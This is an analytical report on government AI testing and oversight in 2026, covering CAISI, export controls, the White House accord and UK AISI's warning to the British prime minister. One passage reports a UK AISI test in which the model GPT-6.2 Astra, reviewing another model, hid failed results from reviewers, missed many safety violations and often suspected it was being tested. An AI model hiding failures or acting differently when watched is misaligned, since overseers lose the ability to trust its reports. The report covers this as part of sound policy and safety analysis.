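Outsiders can study an open-weight model as much as they like without asking the developer for permission or revealing their questions to it. How much this helps depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

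| Who measured it | When | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a longer simulated attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But the institute warned that these results could not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed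 American models. Epoch found a longer lag in October, but it used a different measure, so its finding doesn't show that the gap widened again.

The general figure is also less exact than it looks. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's capability index, lower than Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 was 148 to 159, which includes the 158 that Epoch gave GPT-5.5, a closed model released the same month.

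Even with a lag of half a year, outsiders can still discover plenty. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone with the model and the money could have found this out. UK AISI says that some of its research on what happens inside models requires access to weights.

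The lag is also measured from public release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, outsiders with an open model are seven to ten months behind on hacking, going by UK AISI's figures. Published weights don't show how a model was trained, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 points on the transparency index. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from open models about what AI of a certain ability can do, but much less about whether a particular closed model was trained in a way that taught it to cheat.

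### AI in the companies' research

The companies' claims about automating their own research are among the hardest to check. OpenAI's announcement that it had built an automated research intern relied on its own measurements. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The figure also measures only how much the researchers use the tools, and some of that use could be wasteful.

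Outside evidence is mixed. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of recent acceleration. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026, from Anthropic's models alone, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. When it included other companies' models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals, or that the rivals' older models were better tuned to the tests. METR also concluded that AI was mostly helping researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

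Testers can buy many of the same tools, and some already benefit from them. The transparency index's team used AI agents to search for companies' disclosures. The agents found useful information, but people still had to review every item.

Whether AI speeds up testers as much as developers depends on how they spend their time. Suppose a test takes eight weeks, with four spent writing code and reading results and four spent waiting for access, agreeing terms and preparing secure computers. If AI makes the coding and reading four times faster, the test takes five weeks, which is 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding and reading took no time, the test would take four weeks. Developers also face delays, since chips limit how fast a training run can finish, but they don't have to negotiate for access to their own model.

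Developers can also use their best models before anyone else. A tester who uses a model from the company being tested has to consider whether it will report faults in itself or in a closely related model. Using another company's model avoids some of that problem, if that company has a good enough model and lets the government use it.

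## Whose technical judgement governments acted on in 2026

In 2026 the American government blocked one developer's leading models and delayed another's, and the British prime minister called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. Both governments had their own testers. As far as outsiders can tell, the American testers had little effect on their government's decisions. The British prime minister quoted his government's institute to Parliament, but much of what it told him about the speed of AI research had come from the companies.

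### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

By July 2026 the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, barring the company from supplying them to foreigners without permission, and the models went offline. Transformer reports that CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have run its own tests only days earlier. Its head at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the technology could do. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence, and describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to.

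| Official | Post | Reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | His department formally made the decision, though he seems to have had less influence than some others |
| Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles | Treasury secretary and White House chief of staff | Pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access |
| David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser | Competed for influence over the decision |
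| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director of the National Economic Council | Kept pushing for demands that were friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views |
| Chris Fall | Head of CAISI | Held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials |

Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. They included the national cyber director and the White House staff secretary, but nobody from CAISI. Fall's technical meetings took place the following Monday, when senior officials were already discussing what to do.

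It is unclear whose technical judgement these officials acted on. Anthropic had presented an earlier version of Mythos as exceptionally good at hacking, and UK AISI had confirmed this in April, so the officials could have concluded that the models were dangerous without CAISI's help. If they relied on Anthropic's description, they treated the company as the expert on what its models could do but overruled it on whether to sell them.

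The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI again played only a minor part. The June executive order had made testing before release voluntary. OpenAI probably waited because it feared controls like those on Anthropic or wanted to stay on good terms with the administration, not because it thought officials understood the model better than OpenAI did.

Transformer's account relies partly on anonymous sources, and its article argues for a stronger CAISI, which gave Transformer some reason to stress the centre's weakness. CAISI's results may also have alarmed or reassured officials who never mentioned them to reporters. If the account is broadly right, though, the episode supports the view that access and political choice matter more than capacity. CAISI had the skill to test the models and did so, but people with no particular knowledge of AI decided what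 happened.

The episode fits less well with the idea that developers gain authority as the knowledge gap widens. Anthropic knew more about Mythos than anyone in Washington and still could not keep it on the market. Bessent and Wiles later sided with Anthropic on restoring access, but they could have done so for commercial reasons, without deferring to the company's scientists.

### How CAISI lost its public voice

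In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials then said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

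Critics of this arrangement fear the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention, and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Officials who hear from CAISI every week might consult it before the next decision like the one on Mythos, while outsiders would be less likely to find out what it advised.

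Secrecy would also limit how much expert authority CAISI could build. If CAISI judged a model as well as the Food and Drug Administration judged thalidomide, but nobody could publish that judgement, only a few officials would have reason to trust CAISI more the next time, and most of them would leave with the administration.

President Trump has looked elsewhere for technical advice. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also works on it. Trump commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. Sacks's expertise, as the Associated Press points out, is in technology investment rather than testing models. The council could still ask CAISI for evidence,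 so it isn't yet clear whose evidence the report will contain.

The Associated Press also reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned of AI's dangers. The resignation may not have caused the changes, which also followed months of alarming incidents. If it contributed, one former employee speaking in public had more effect than CAISI's testers had in private. People may have believed him because he had worked at Anthropic and was now criticising its industry.

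Some of CAISI's weakness may be technical. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. In his example of an agent that books a flight, a tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way, so testers have to examine every step. Officials can more easily ignore an institute that has no settled method to offer them, which gives some support to the view that the gap is widening. But the lack of a method for agents cannot explain why the administration stopped CAISI from publishing the assessments it already knew how to do.

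### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee at each company responsible for safety. No court can enforce the accord. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

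Under the accord, the developer's own staff check a model first, and then an auditor does. Boeing's employees similarly checked their own company's work when they certified parts of the 737 MAX, but by law the Federal Aviation Administration had the final decision. CAISI can still test models under its separate agreements with the companies, but the accord lets an official who wants reassurance about a model ask for the auditor's opinion instead of CAISI's.

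Several of the companies' leaders said voluntary promises were not enough. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, describes their proposals of 30 November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block a training run or a release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and said developers should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

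Amodei first called for oversight on 12 September, and eleven weeks later the government had passed no new laws. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies would use to protect themselves from competition. He argued that a big developer with a single family of models could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that build many small custom models could not. AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

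The administration therefore accepted that the companies could police themselves, but did not act when two of the leading ones said that this would not work. If it had simply been deferring to the better-informed party, it should have taken this unwelcome advice just as seriously. Amodei's case rested partly on a claim about the technology, that companies racing each other may lose control of what they build. Developers are about as well placed as anyone to judge that, even if they have no special expertise in policy and Sacks was right to consider who would profit from Amodei's proposals. The government did not treat their judgement as a reason to legislate.

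### A proposal for the industry to regulate itself

Clayton may go further and let the industry write the safety and security standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that he may let the industry's leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation.

Clayton knows such a body from finance. He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and fines them. The firms pay for it, but nearly all that serve the public must belong to it, and the SEC must approve its rules. An AI version without compulsory membership or government approval would have much less power over a developer that disliked its standards.

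The American nuclear industry offers a closer comparison, because its main concern is accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put heavy pressure on the plant's owner, whose top executives left. The institute's inspectors had understood the problem much earlier, but the managers paid attention only after the government closed the plant.

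A self-regulatory body could improve on the present arrangements by comparing several companies' unreleased models and incident reports, but the comparison would belong to the companies. Officials would also need enough skill to judge the body's standards. If CAISI lost staff and practice in the meantime, the government would have to rely on the industry's assessment of those standards too.

CAISI's treatment and the accord together favour the view that political choice decides whose expertise counts. CAISI kept testing models while its public role shrank, so a sudden loss of ability cannot explain the change. But self-regulation could eventually produce the outcome that the widening-gap view predicts if government testers lost practice, as engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did.

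### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI

By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give more money and support to CAISI, the agency that tests its systems, according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI may simply want competent oversight. CAISI had already found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and CAISI's colleagues elsewhere in government know things about weapons that OpenAI's staff can't lawfully learn. Officials had also blocked a rival's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. A company that expects the government to interfere would rather deal with engineers who follow a known procedure than with a changing group of presidential advisers.

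The other reading is that OpenAI wants official testing to make its products more credible. A hospital or bank choosing an AI system has little reason to believe the seller's safety claims, but may be impressed that the government tested it. More money for CAISI would make that endorsement more valuable. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of models are safe and that every safe model passes CAISI's test.

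| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe models that pass anyway | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that a model which passed is safe | 89% | 98% |

A developer confident in its model gains from the stronger test even if it cares only about sales, so the request for funding is consistent with both readings.

Companies that want only credibility and companies that want effective oversight differ over what should happen when a model fails. Suppose CAISI uses the strong test on half of all models, companies announce every pass, and CAISI keeps failures secret. A customer who hears nothing about a model can't tell whether it failed or CAISI never tested it, and should put the chance that it is safe at about 68%. If CAISI published its failures, the customer would know which models to avoid. A company interested only in credibility would therefore want a skilled, well-funded tester that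 doesn't publish bad news. A company that wanted effective oversight would accept publication, and perhaps a power to block releases.

OpenAI's position on publishing failures would thus be better evidence of its motives than its position on funding. Altman and Brockman's call for developers to prove their safeguards fits the first reading, although proposing such a rule is much easier than obeying one. OpenAI could also have both motives, since different people in the company may support CAISI for different reasons.

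The credibility an official test lends also depends on whom people trust. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. A government test might therefore do little to reassure the public, even if it impressed a bank's security staff.

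The survey predates the hacking incidents of 2026, and its questions were about conduct rather than knowledge. Someone can believe that OpenAI knows its models better than anyone and still expect it to behave irresponsibly. To measure expert authority, pollsters would have to ask whom people would believe if a company and a government institute disagreed about what a model could do.

### The letter to Andy Burnham

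On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He quoted a letter that de Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of UK AISI, had written to him the day before. They believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

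On 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace of progress, and asked what governments should do. His office said his view that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement came from conversations with both the institute and the companies' leaders. He planned to speak to Altman a few days later.

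De Zoete and Burnikell argue that companies could become less able to control AI just as it starts to improve faster, even if people still do part of the research. Companies are using AI to do more of the work of building the next models. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

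Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the letter drew on three years of UK AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. The table shows which of the main figures reported by journalists came from the letter and which came from the institute's related research.

| What the figure measures | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks at Anthropic in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic |
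| Research work at Anthropic that involves AI substantially | More than 90% | Anthropic |
| Work by AI agents that an average OpenAI researcher directs each day | Almost six 8-hour days, up from about half a day early in the year | OpenAI |
| Value of OpenAI researchers' use of agents in September, at the prices customers pay | About twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares | OpenAI |
| Known safety violations that GPT-6.2 Astra missed when reviewing transcripts | In 19% of transcripts, or 51% when it could also read the chain of thought | UK AISI |

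The evidence for the first step, that AI is taking over AI research, came mostly from the companies. According to Paktechstan's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, nobody had independently audited the main figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. To check them, the institute would have needed the companies' internal records. The figures also measure how much the companies use AI, not how fast their research is progressing, and OpenAI sets the prices it uses to value its agents' work.

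The evidence for the later steps came more from UK AISI. Its test of GPT-6.2 Astra is relevant to whether companies could trust AI to check other AI. Astra hid failed results from reviewers, and it overlooked more violations when it had more information about the other model's reasoning. In 85% of runs, Astra suspected it was being tested, which was also a limitation of the institute's earlier Astra tests. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the prime minister's warning to the institute's measurements of hacking ability, which did not depend on any company's account of its own research.

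De Zoete and Burnikell presented the companies' figures alongside their own results. According to Inc. Russia, they also acknowledged that progress could be slowed by shortages of chips and training data and by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Still, if the developers had exaggerated how much of their research AI was doing, the institute might not have been able to tell. Because Burnham's listeners heard the warning from a public institute, it sounded more independent of the companies than some of its evidence was.

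The institute may also have had incomplete access to models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the House of Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If the Financial Times report was accurate, the institute had to rely on Anthropic for information about that model, while Amodei, whom Burnham consulted separately, did not have to. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter raised the related problem of companies using models internally for months before releasing them.

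Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" that would require developers to be open about risks and let independent experts check how they manage them. Hassabis endorsed the call the same day, and Amodei and OpenAI had made broadly similar proposals. This agreement makes it impossible to tell whom Burnham would have followed if the institute had been much more or less worried than the companies.

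With that reservation, this episode is stronger evidence that governments are catching up than anything the American government did in 2026. Burnham asked his institute to publish its letter, quoted the letter's conclusion to Parliament and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. On the narrower question of who knows how fast AI research is speeding up, the companies' figures in the letter support the view that the gap is widening. Politics also mattered, since Burnham chose to give the institute a public role in the same year that the White House took CAISI's away.

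He also asked the institute to help write the rules. UK AISI planned to publish draft standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The standards would cover how companies monitor their most advanced models, what they disclose about automated research and how they manage risk. If developers adopted them, the institute would gain some of the power companies now have to define what counts as safe.

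But the standards are to be voluntary, and Burnham has only asked the companies to be transparent. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that developers were unlikely to be transparent by choice and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a rule could give UK AISI the internal records it would need to check the companies' figures before it next briefs a prime minister.
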